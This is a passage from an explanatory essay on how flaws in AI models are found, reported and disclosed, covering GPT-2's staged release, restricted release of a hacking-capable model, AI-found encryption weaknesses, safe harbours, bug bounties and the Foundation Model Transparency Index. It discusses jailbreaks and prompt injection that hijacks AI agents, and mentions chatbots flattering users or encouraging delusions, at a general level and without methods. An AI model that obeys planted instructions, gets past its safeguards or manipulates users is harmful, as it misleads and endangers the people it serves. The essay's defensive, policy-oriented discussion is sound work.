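But the model leaves out several reasons to publish even without a fix. People who know about a flaw can protect themselves, for example by taking the AI model out of a sensitive product. If a warning reduces the daily harm by more than 95% in the first case, or more than 70% in the second, publishing does less harm than secrecy. Other developers can avoid building the same flaw into their next AI model. The model also treats r as fixed, but the chance that somebody else finds a flaw grows with time, so a flaw worth keeping secret for a month may not be worth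 keeping secret for five years.

### GPT-2

The best-known early attempt to delay publication in AI involved a whole model, OpenAI's GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly coherent paragraphs. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released the smallest of four versions immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full one, with 1.5 billion weights, in November. The danger came from readers' inability to spot machine-written text, which no software patch could fix. OpenAI intended the delay to give researchers time to study the smaller versions and prepare defences.

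It also gave other people time to copy the model. In August 2019 two computer science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own version of the full-size GPT-2, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. In the calculation above, r had reached 1 within about six months. OpenAI had published its general method, so anyone with the skill and the money could train a similar model.

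When OpenAI released the full model, it summarised what it had learned in *GPT-2: 1.5B Release* (2019). In a survey by Cornell University researchers, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the next largest version, which was already public. OpenAI's own detector recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, which the company did not consider accurate enough for the detector to be used alone. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

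That last finding is consistent both with the critics' view that the danger was exaggerated and with the view that the delay worked. The copy is some evidence against the second view, since it was available for more than two months without any known wave of abuse. The staged release did make each step small. A developer that publishes a weak version first can still change its mind about releasing the strong one.

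### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic decided against a general release of its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Instead, through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software.

Anthropic gave the strong model to defenders first, whereas OpenAI had started by giving everyone a weaker GPT-2. Defenders with the model find and fix flaws sooner, which shortens t, and attackers without it are less likely to find the same flaws, which keeps r down. The plan depends on defenders fixing flaws as fast as they find them. At the launch, Anthropic said that more than 99% of the vulnerabilities the model had found were still unpatched.

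Anthropic described some repaired flaws in detail. For others it published only a cryptographic fingerprint of the report, a short code that reveals nothing about the contents but lets the company prove later that it had written the report by the date the code was published. This is about as much as a company can disclose about a flaw without helping anyone exploit it. But it does little for users, who can't tell from a fingerprint whether their software is affected.

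Epoch AI, a research institute, reviewed the public evidence on the AI model Mythos in *Are Mythos' Cyber Capabilities Overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. If that is right, the common compromise of publishing a flaw without instructions for exploiting it becomes less effective. The compromise works because most readers can't work out the instructions themselves, and a model that is good at exploitation can do it for them. Attackers already studied patches in the early 2000s, and such a model would help them turn a patch into an attack sooner, which leaves less time for users who install updates late.

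The head start was short. On 9 June 2026, about two months after the restricted release, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. OpenAI later took a similar approach with its Astra model, which it said in September had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly but at first give only trusted testers access to its strongest hacking abilities.

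Under restricted release, the developer chooses who gets protected, a drawback that the calculation doesn't capture. A large company inside the programme can repair its systems while a hospital outside it waits. Outsiders also find it harder to judge whether the danger is as great as the developer says. Axios pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public while assuring governments that their models were not unacceptably risky. A company in that position has reasons to play down the danger, and also to advertise how powerful its model is.

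### The encryption weaknesses of December 2026

A company can sensibly publish one weakness and withhold another. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic used Mythos Preview to find better attacks on two cryptographic algorithms, the mathematical methods that keep online data private. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly describes both attacks. One is on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and the other is on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so A in the calculation was zero for the time being, and publication could stop people from adopting a weak scheme. Other cryptographers could also check the work easily, by testing whether an attack recovers the key.

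The findings that caused alarm in December were different, because they concerned encryption that people rely on now. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, issued a statement with two other cybersecurity offices. The officials said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA did not specify which systems were affected, but it urged the operators of classified and military networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Eight large technology companies supported a faster transition (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

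On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI that gave a few more details. Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses had always been present in the underlying mathematics and did not affect the post-quantum standards. Both companies had promptly reported them to the government and had since restricted access to the findings. The companies would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

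The officials and the companies disclosed that a flaw existed but withheld its location and the method. People immediately began to guess, and Soghoian (2026) collects their guesses in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. The maintainer of a well-known cryptography library looked at which algorithms the NSA's guidance told operators to remove, and inferred that the discovery might concern a common type of elliptic-curve encryption. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard the same from a source. The head of Cloudflare, a large internet company, advised people to assume that both main kinds of web encryption were affected, while a former NSA official said that everyone was reading too much into the advisories. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets the civilian standards, named no algorithms either.

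The ambiguity caused harm. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, says that the week's warnings unsettled cryptocurrency markets. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, cites experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly. Soghoian worries about the panic because rushing to replace encryption can take down important systems. Lattice research that Anthropic had published openly on 30 November added to the confusion because readers mixed it up with the secret findings. The research dealt with the mathematics behind the new standards and was unrelated to those findings.

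Announcing the problem was probably still better than saying nothing. The companies said they would move their own systems to the new algorithms in the first half of 2027, instead of taking several years as previously planned. Suppose, again only for illustration, that the warning shortens the wait from 1,000 days to 200. If r stays at 0.05, expected harm falls from 50A to 10A, and the warning is worthwhile unless it makes attackers more than five times as likely to find the flaw. If r is 0.3, expected harm without a warning is 300A. The warning would then be better even if it led every attacker straight to the method, since expected harm would be 200A. Publishing the method as well would make sense only if it sped up the transition a great deal further, but replacing encryption across the internet is slow however much people know about the flaw.

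The main dispute is over the value of r. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months, which suggests that others could too, although neither has said whether they found the same ones. The calculation also ignores that a spy who has already recorded encrypted messages may be able to read them years later, even after the sender has changed to a better algorithm. No fix can protect those messages, which is a reason both to keep the method secret and to warn people early, before they send more.

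### Withholding findings and stopping research

The debate soon moved from whether to publish findings to whether to do the research at all. According to Faisal, the New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, adds that Google was involved to a lesser extent. The companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

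Reports disagree about whether all three companies paused. VandeHei found it unclear, and the joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI mentioned no pause. Constantin (2026), citing Reuters in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, writes that all three had paused and that new rules might require researchers to hold security clearances and give the government a "first look" at findings. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter as its sources for the plans for sweeping restrictions. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reports that on 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and denied that it was slowing AI.

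There is a serious argument for a pause. According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the companies' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. Unpublished research can leak, so even doing the research raises r. If attackers are most likely to learn of a weakness through theft, having fewer people work on it under tighter security is a sensible precaution.

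The cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser thinks the greater danger is that someone else will discover a flaw independently. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts that researchers should disclose threatening findings carefully and allow time for repairs, but does not see this as a reason to slow the research. Cryptographers trust an algorithm because many people have tried and failed to break it, and nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. If American researchers stop looking, their rivals may find the next weakness first, and defenders will have no warning. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products and so has a commercial interest, but many others agreed. Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential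 restrictions*, found both large companies and independent experts insisting that controls on research would harm national security.

The disagreement is partly about facts that outsiders can't see, such as how well the companies guard their findings and how close their foreign competitors are. Whatever those facts are, Goldwasser's distinction between withholding a method for a few months and halting the research still applies, because only a halt deprives defenders of the knowledge they need to prepare.

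A government "first look" creates another problem, because an agency that breaks codes may want a weakness to stay unfixed. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew of these weaknesses before the companies reported them, and notes that only people with access to classified information could say. The US government has a formal process for weighing secrecy against safety when it learns of a vulnerability, but Soghoian thinks it favours secrecy. Soghoian would prefer the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them talk in public, and to have NIST speak for it instead of the NSA.

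## How can an outsider report a flaw in a proprietary model?

Anthropic and OpenAI found the encryption weaknesses in their own research and could report them directly to the government. Outsiders who find a flaw in a company's model rarely have that kind of access. The pharmacist in Mombasa who noticed the wrong Swahili doses can't be sure whether the company allows testing or which of its email addresses takes reports about bad advice.

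The most detailed proposal for helping outsiders report flaws is *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre, Klyman and 32 colleagues, some of them from Google, Microsoft and the bug-reporting company HackerOne. They argue that AI lacks three things that computer security has: a habit of reporting flaws, channels for the reports, and legal protection for those who report. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), people either email a flaw to the developer and never hear back, or post it on social media to shame the company, and neither approach ensures that the flaw is fixed.

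### Permission to test

The pharmacist has only one bad answer, which is weak evidence. Sending the same question 200 times with a short script would produce much better evidence, but it might break the chatbot's terms of service. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel point out that such terms may prohibit "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection, and that a broad reading of the terms deters people from looking for flaws. In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre said that researchers fear losing their accounts, which has happened at many companies, and hurting their chances of a job there.

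The law only partly protects outsiders who report flaws. In 2022 the US Department of Justice said it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the main American anti-hacking law. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, thinks this policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*. The policy also doesn't stop a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) examined the major developers' own policies and found that none offered comprehensive protection.

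A safe harbour is a promise or legal rule that researchers acting in good faith will not face a lawsuit or a ban for testing a system. Its wording determines which research is protected. IBM (2025) protects people who look for "a security flaw or vulnerability", which would leave out someone who finds that a model recommends a wrong dose in ordinary use, without an attack. In January, HackerOne (2026) launched a separate safe harbour for AI research that covers unintended outputs and attempts to get past safeguards. Companies that run their reporting programmes through HackerOne can adopt it, and those that do promise not to take legal action over such research.

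Companies can choose whether to adopt HackerOne's safe harbour. According to HackerOne's guide, new programmes get the security version by default but have to switch on the AI version themselves. Adopting either version doesn't expand which products and problems a company accepts reports about. HackerOne also defines its safe harbour in terms of legal action, whereas Longpre and Klyman's group wants protection from punitive account bans as well. For most researchers, a ban is probably more likely than legal action.

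Developers reasonably worry that such promises could also protect people who misuse their models. Someone who wants instructions for making a weapon may type the same prompts as a researcher checking the safeguards, and can claim to be a researcher when the company closes the account. Longpre and Appel would therefore protect only those who follow rules of engagement, chiefly to do no harm to users, protect people's privacy and report what they find responsibly. The duty to report is especially useful for telling the two apart, because someone who wanted the instructions for their own use has no reason to send them to the company. But that person could still file a report after getting caught.

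The other problem is who decides whether research was done in good faith. HackerOne excludes research done for extortion, but it also holds that a company should not judge good faith on its own or withdraw protection afterwards. This protects critics from a company that dislikes their findings. If the two sides can't agree, though, HackerOne only refers them to best practices and standards, which are of little help to a student whose account the company has suspended.

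### Writing the report

Longpre and Klyman's group designed a standard flaw report so that engineers can check a claim and decide how urgent it is. The table shows its main fields, with invented entries for the Swahili case.

| Field | What the pharmacist could enter |
|---|---|
| System | The chatbot's Android app, with its version number, used in Kenya |
| Time | 3 to 5 November, with the time of each answer |
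| Description | Gives the adult dose of a painkiller for a two-year-old |
| How to reproduce it | The exact Swahili question, asked in a new chat each time |
| Policy violated | The company's statement that its dosing advice follows national guidelines |
| Tags for setting priorities | Physical injury, children, no attacker needed |
| How often it happens | 12 of 200 answers |

Ordinary software reports seldom need the last field, because a bug in a program usually appears every time someone repeats the same steps. A language model can answer the same question differently each time. If 12 of 200 answers are wrong, the observed error rate is 6%, and the true rate is probably between about 3.5% and 10%. An engineer who tries the question five times will most likely see nothing wrong and may close the report. The rate also shows how serious the flaw is, because at 6% about 600 of every 10,000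 parents who ask will get the wrong dose.

Existing forms don't make it easy to report a flaw. The FLARE-AI study by Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Developers said they need to know the exact version of a model, how the person reached it (for instance, through a website or another company's app) and where, but most forms asked only for the model's name. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports, which matters to a researcher who may have broken the terms of service to find the flaw.

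Some evidence is illegal to send. If an image generator produces sexual images of children, the person who discovers this may commit a crime by keeping the images, even to report them. Only one of the 12 systems, the AI Incident Database, gave guidance on this.

The report also has to reach the right company. The firm behind the medical chatbot may well have built it on another developer's model, and the pharmacist cannot tell whose. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, recommend that such firms forward reports to the model's developer or say publicly which AI services they depend on. They read the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no public channel for reports, compared with only 8% of the developers of the underlying models.

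### What companies accept

When a report arrives, the company's staff decide whether it is genuine, whether it falls within the scope of their programme and how urgent it is. Security engineers call this triage. Many companies also pay outsiders for valid reports through a bug bounty.

Only 18% of the companies that Piao and colleagues studied mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The table shows how often those policies accepted or excluded some of the main kinds of flaws.

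| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data that the user should not see | 9 | 0 |
| Copying the model or its secrets (model extraction) | 9 | 1 |
| Hidden instructions that hijack the model (prompt injection) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Prompts that defeat the safeguards (jailbreaks) | 3 | 8 |
| False statements presented as fact (hallucination) | 1 | 6 |

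Companies readily accept reports of flaws that resemble ordinary security failures or threaten their own property. The Swahili doses belong near the bottom of the table, as do many of the harms that reach the news. In the AI Incident Database, discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents involving these companies, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports about such problems. The gap is large, though press attention probably inflates the 41%.

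The companies gave several reasons for excluding flaws. Meta excluded problems that nobody can consistently reproduce. Google noted that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing all jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible". OpenAI argued that such problems "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Seven companies said the supposed flaw was expected behavior.

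Piao and colleagues fairly point out that nobody expects a spell-checker to refuse to correct the spelling in an abusive letter, so AI companies already face a higher standard than other software makers. A user who works hard to make a chatbot swear has hardly found a flaw that needs an engineer's attention. The argument is much weaker in the painkiller case, because the parent asked an ordinary question and the company offered the chatbot for that purpose. A flaw that is hard to fix is still a flaw, and the company may need to warn people or withdraw the feature.

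Since Piao and colleagues collected their data, OpenAI (2026) has opened a public bounty for safety problems that are not security vulnerabilities. It covers, for example, text planted by a stranger that tricks a user's AI agent into leaking private information, if the attack works at least half the time. Jailbreaks remain outside the public programme. OpenAI may also pay, case by case, for other flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a specific remedy. The flaw in the Swahili doses might qualify if OpenAI had made the chatbot, because switching off dosing answers in Swahili is a specific remedy.

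The 50% rule keeps engineers from spending time on results that nobody can repeat, but it is a poor measure of danger. A planted instruction that works 6% of the time would still hijack about 600 of every 10,000 agents that read it.

The biggest advertised rewards are open to a narrower group. OpenAI's private programme pays $50,000 for a universal jailbreak (a technique that defeats the safeguards across many different prompts) that works on a set of biological safety questions. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which researchers have to apply to join, pays up to $35,000 for much the same thing. These sums show that the companies treat some jailbreaks as serious, even if their general policies exclude them.

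Developers who widen their scope can expect far more reports, many of them wrong, and time spent checking those delays the repair of real flaws. A popular chatbot has hundreds of millions of users, any of whom can submit a screenshot of an answer they dislike. Language models also make it easy to write a plausible report about a flaw that doesn't exist, and at least one company in the study by Piao and colleagues requires people to disclose whether they used AI to write their reports.

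A better form only partly solves this problem. FLARE-AI, the reporting system that Longpre and colleagues built after their survey, has six required fields and asks further questions only when they apply. People with more evidence can add up to about 30 fields. The group has not yet measured whether the system speeds up triage.

A trial at the 2024 DEF CON hacker conference tested a more promising way to handle disputed flaws. Participants received a document that stated what the AI model was for and what it should not do. They had to submit statistically valid reports, and an independent panel settled disagreements with the vendor. This works only if the developer writes down the intended behaviour beforehand. The Swahili report would be easy to judge this way, because no sensible document would allow adult doses for toddlers. A complaint that a chatbot flatters its users too much would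 be harder to judge, because people disagree about how much flattery is acceptable.

### The fix, and how to check it

A software company can often fix a flaw by changing a few lines of code, and whoever found it can repeat the attack to see whether it still works. With a language model, the company may retrain the model, add a filter or change the hidden instructions, and any of these may make the error rarer without removing it. Suppose the company announces a fix, and the pharmacist then asks the Swahili question 20 times and gets a correct answer every time. If the error rate were still 6%, the chance of 20 correct answers would be 29%. The pharmacist would need about 50 correct answers in a row to bring that chance below 5%. Even then, the error might reappear when the question is worded differently.

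Sometimes the company does nothing about a reported flaw. Piao and colleagues describe earlier research which found that a single invisible character could disrupt several commercial language products. The researchers told the companies but received little response, and most of the model providers did not fix the flaw at the time. Formal policies may have helped a little. About 65% of the policies that mention AI now commit the company to some timeline for its response, compared with 31% of policies that don't mention AI.

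The usual process for reporting software flaws works well for some AI flaws. If a prompt makes a chatbot reveal another customer's data, it makes sense for the finder to report the flaw privately, the company to fix it, and the details then to be published, much as with any other software. The process works much less well when the flaw is a tendency to give bad advice, because the company and the finder may never agree that it has been fixed.

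### When to publish

Confidentiality terms vary, even within one company. In its general disclosure policy, quoted by CyberScoop, Anthropic asks researchers to coordinate the timing of publication but supports their right to publish. Its model safety bounty has much stricter terms. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not reveal any jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed it.

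This makes some sense for biological weapons, because a technique that no longer works on one company's model may still work on another's. But that is also a reason to tell the other developers, which participants can't do without permission. A researcher who cares more about publishing than about the money may prefer to stay outside the programme and test the public version.

In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of August 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, separates security vulnerabilities from what it calls behavioural flaws. A problem counts as a security vulnerability only if it is reproducible, is widely agreed to be undesirable, gives real help to malicious people in the near term, and has a feasible, specific technical fix. This category includes universal jailbreaks and a small number of other severe safeguard failures. Transluce generally tells the developer about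 a vulnerability first and publishes within 60 days, unless both sides agree on a longer delay and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem.

For behavioural flaws, such as flattery, manipulation, hate speech and bad responses to people in mental distress, Transluce decides case by case whether to give the developer advance notice. It treats these flaws separately because a delay is useful only if somebody can use the time to fix the flaw and attackers would benefit from hearing about it early. Nobody knows how to train flattery out of a model in 60 days, and the news that a chatbot encourages delusions helps users choose a safer product but is of little use to criminals.

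The Swahili doses fall between the two categories because they can cause harm without an attacker but can be fixed quickly. A day's notice would probably be enough. Developers can fairly object that they can't predict how much notice a case-by-case rule will give them, and that seeing the findings early would let them correct mistakes before publication. Transluce's approach is less predictable for developers but leaves it freer to warn people quickly.

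Transluce's policy also has several exceptions. Transluce may withhold details that would mainly help attackers, particularly for open-weight models that nobody can reliably patch, and it may keep back some of its test prompts to check later whether a fix works. Developers that offer no safe harbour, or that have retaliated against researchers, may get no advance notice, which gives companies a practical reason to adopt a safe harbour. An agreement that Transluce signs in return for special access can override the whole policy, although Transluce says it will try to keep to the policy's spirit.

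Transluce wrote the policy partly to meet AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations that the AI Evaluator Forum issued in 2025. The standard requires evaluators to publish and follow a responsible disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they discover. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the forum's founders include Transluce, METR and the research organisation RAND, and the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard.

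AEF-1 covers much more than disclosure. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as requiring that evaluators have sufficient access to the model, enough computing power and time, and control over their methods and how they present the results. SecureBio, which tests whether models could help people make biological weapons, applies the standard by letting developers point out confidential business information before publication but not remove unfavourable findings. AEF-1 does not bind a pharmacist, who is not a professional evaluator and has never heard of it. It mainly helps readers and companies judge organisations that regularly evaluate models.

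### Flaws that several companies share

Someone who finds a flaw and wants to warn every developer whose model may share it currently has to fill in a different form for each. Longpre and Klyman's group therefore proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would receive a standard report and pass it to everyone who could help fix the flaw, including data suppliers, model developers, app makers and government agencies. The public would learn of the flaw after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the centre would set the delay and handle requests to extend it.

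In April 2025 the group was in talks about a pilot, but no dedicated centre for AI flaws appears to have opened by late 2026. Computer security has had coordinators for decades, and some, such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, now accept reports of AI vulnerabilities too. They mostly handle security problems, so they probably wouldn't suit a report about a model's medical advice in Swahili.

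FLARE-AI is the closest substitute. It can send one report to dozens of developers, security agencies and incident databases, and the person who found the flaw chooses the recipients. Longpre and colleagues developed it with help from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, among others, and several organisations have committed to connecting their systems to it. It had a working demonstration by the time they described it in June 2026.

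The system does not store reports centrally. This is a sensible precaution, because a collection of unrepaired flaws would be very attractive to attackers, but it means that nobody can look up how many reports a company received or how many flaws it fixed. Making reporting easier also makes it easier to send a false or malicious report to many companies at once, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that people could abuse the system without proper access controls. FLARE-AI only delivers the report, so the pharmacist still has to choose a deadline, argue with the company about whether the flaw is real, and decide when to warn parents.

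## How much do AI companies publish today?

The pharmacist in Mombasa would have had less to prove if the company had published its chatbot's error rate in every language. Companies do publish some information about their models without waiting for a complaint. The main measure of how much they publish is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities launched in 2023. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as GPT or Claude, on which companies build many products. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies, most of which have since released newer models.

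### How the scoring works

The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities, risks and safeguards, and 36 cover its use after release. The team scores one flagship model per company.

In spring 2025 the Foundation Model Transparency Index team asked 23 companies to submit a report answering every indicator, and seven did. The team wrote reports for six more, including Anthropic and xAI, by searching public documents with some help from an AI agent. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined and were not scored. One company said its staff were too busy. Stanford CRFM, which hosts the index, reports in its summary *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) that 30% of the companies approached agreed to submit reports,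 down from 74% a year earlier.

Two researchers scored each answer separately. They agreed on 89% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then saw its scores and could correct or add to its answers, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

Under the first indicator in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, a developer earns a point for disclosing how it acquires training data, such as by crawling the web, licensing data or hiring people to write it. OpenAI said the data for its o3 model included publicly available information from the internet, information from partners, and information from users, trainers and researchers. It got no point because this left the exact methods unclear. For example, "publicly available" could mean a ready-made dataset or OpenAI's own crawl.

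The researchers' model answer is hardly longer. In it, an imaginary company says that it crawls the web, licenses data and generates data with other models, and that it uses neither new human-made data nor data from its own products. OpenAI did earn the point for web crawling by naming its crawler, GPTBot, and explaining how website owners can block it.

### The scores

The average was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025.

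| Company | Flagship model's weights | Score in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Open | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | Closed | 72 | +16 |
| AI21 Labs | Open | 66 | Fell by less than 10 |
| Anthropic | Closed | 46 | −5 |
| Google | Closed | 41 | −6 |
| Amazon | Closed | 39 | −2 |
| OpenAI | Closed | 35 | −14 |
| DeepSeek | Open | 32 | Not scored in 2024 |
| Meta | Open | 31 | −29 |
| Alibaba | Open | 26 | Not scored in 2024 |
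| Mistral | Closed | 18 | −37 |
| Midjourney | Closed | 14 | Not scored in 2024 |
| xAI | Closed | 14 | Not scored in 2024 |

Meta had the highest score in 2023. Its technical report for Llama 2 listed the kinds of content the company had tried to prevent, including unqualified medical advice. For Llama 4, it published neither a technical report nor a similar list. Mistral replaced its open-weight flagship model with a closed one and earned no points for disclosing what goes into the model. OpenAI stopped naming Microsoft as its supplier of computing power, and it disclosed much less about how it enforces its usage rules in the system card for o3 than in the one for GPT-4.

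The five open-weight developers averaged 50 and the eight closed ones 35, but scores varied widely among the open-weight developers. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are far more influential, averaged 30, below the closed developers' average. Anyone can download and test these companies' models, but that doesn't reveal what the companies already know. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that the safety sections of open-weight model cards often contain only general warnings, such as "may generate harmful content", without describing any test or observed failure. It also found that popular models were no better documented than obscure ones.

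The three highest scorers all sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand more information because they take on some of the risk when they build a product on someone else's model. Amazon also sells its models to businesses but scored only 39, so having business customers doesn't guarantee openness. Still, a hospital group can ask about the training data when it negotiates a contract, an opportunity that a parent using a free chatbot doesn't have.

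### What companies leave out

Companies publish the most information on subjects where customers or lawyers require it. On average, they earned 69% of the points both for their acceptable use policies and for information about the model's release, such as terms of use and lists of changes. They earned only 26% for computing power and 15% for basic properties of the training data, such as its size and languages.

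The mix of languages in the data would be a useful clue about the Swahili painkiller doses, but at most two of the 13 companies disclosed it. Even that disclosure might not have helped the pharmacist, because the indicator covers only languages that make up at least 1% of the data.

Disclosure about usage was almost as low, at 25%. No company gave detailed figures for how much people use its flagship model, although Anthropic published an analysis of what users wanted in a million conversations.

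The lack of usage figures also makes AI's environmental impact harder to assess. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the main facts about the energy, emissions or water involved in training their models. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026) found that Google publishes the energy use and emissions of an average prompt to its Gemini apps but nothing comparable for training. Nobody can calculate the total from per-prompt figures without knowing the number of prompts. Meta does publish training emissions, but the result depends heavily on the accounting method. It reported 1,999 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for Llama 4 based on the local electricity supply, and zero after counting its purchases of renewable energy.

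### Why published test results are of limited use

Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published risk tests at release. Incentives explain much of this difference, because high ability scores help sell a model, while a published risk could help someone who later sues the company.

Outsiders can rarely repeat the tests that companies publish. They need the exact prompts and code, because small changes in how a test is run can change the score a lot. Only AI21 Labs and IBM released these for tests of ability, and only IBM did so for tests of risk. Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published results on how well their safeguards work, but no company released enough for outsiders to reproduce such results.

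Test questions can also leak into the training data. Suppose the medical chatbot's maker reports 98% accuracy on 500 dosing questions. If 400 of them were in the training data with their answers, the chatbot may have memorised those answers, and the score is weak evidence of how well it would handle a question that a parent words differently. Developers can search their training data for test questions, but none of the 13 disclosed how much overlap they found.

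Readers may not know who paid for a test either. Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, in November 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI's funding of the test became public only on 20 December, the day the company announced a record score on it. Epoch AI later admitted that it should have been more open about the relationship. Readers had assumed that the test was independent, though the funding doesn't show that the score was wrong.

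### How far to trust the index

The drop in the average score from 58 to 41 overstates how much disclosure fell, because four of the 13 companies were new to the index and averaged under 22. The nine companies with scores in both years averaged about 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025, a fall of five or six points rather than 17.

The researchers also changed most of the 100 indicators. They wrote 55 new ones, revised 36 and left only nine the same. Some became stricter. A company could once earn a point for saying that its model was capable of "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. Some of the remaining fall may therefore reflect stricter indicators. But a few companies did stop publishing facts that they had published before. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025.

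The scores partly reflect the effort companies put into reporting. Companies that submitted their own reports averaged 54, and those that left the work to the researchers averaged 25. The gap seems to arise both because companies can disclose information that researchers couldn't find and because companies that refuse to report are more secretive. Even on six indicators that anyone can check, such as whether the weights are open, the companies that submitted reports scored higher, with 4.6 points against 3.5.

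Developers can earn some points without disclosing the information requested. For example, a developer that can't report its energy use because its cloud supplier has the figures can earn the point by explaining this. Each indicator also counts equally, so an organisation chart is worth as much as a published risk test. IBM's score of 95 is evidence that a company can answer nearly all of these questions and stay in business, but not that its models are the safest. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes another way of scoring documentation, warns that developers may present complete paperwork as proof of rigorous testing.

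Different questions can produce much higher scores. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for AI in the German public sector, scored 39 models on 21 questions based on the documentation requirements of the EU's AI Act. The average was 64%. Two of Meta's small Llama 3.2 models each earned 31 of the 42 available points, or 74%, whereas Llama 4 earned 31 of 100 on the Stanford index. This comparison shows why a transparency percentage means little without the list of questions behind it. It can't show that Meta's documentation got worse, because the models differ as well as the questions.

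### System cards and risk reports in 2026

Leading developers' system cards can be very long. The September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra has about 28,000 words, according to Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a collection of 28 such documents. The card for its successor, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, covers OpenAI's internal use of the models, the dangers of biological weapons, hacking and AI that improves itself, and how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks. Mowshowitz skipped many routine passages, though he thinks they belong in the card in case something goes wrong.

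Even in a long report, the numbers can be hard to interpret. OpenAI's system card for *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, a model from March 2026, describes tests in which simulated users try to get the model to violate OpenAI's policies over a long conversation. These tests are more realistic than single questions, but OpenAI reports the share of the model's messages that comply with its policies, not the share of conversations in which every message does. If 99% of messages comply and violations occur independently, about 18% of conversations with 20 replies will contain at least one violation.

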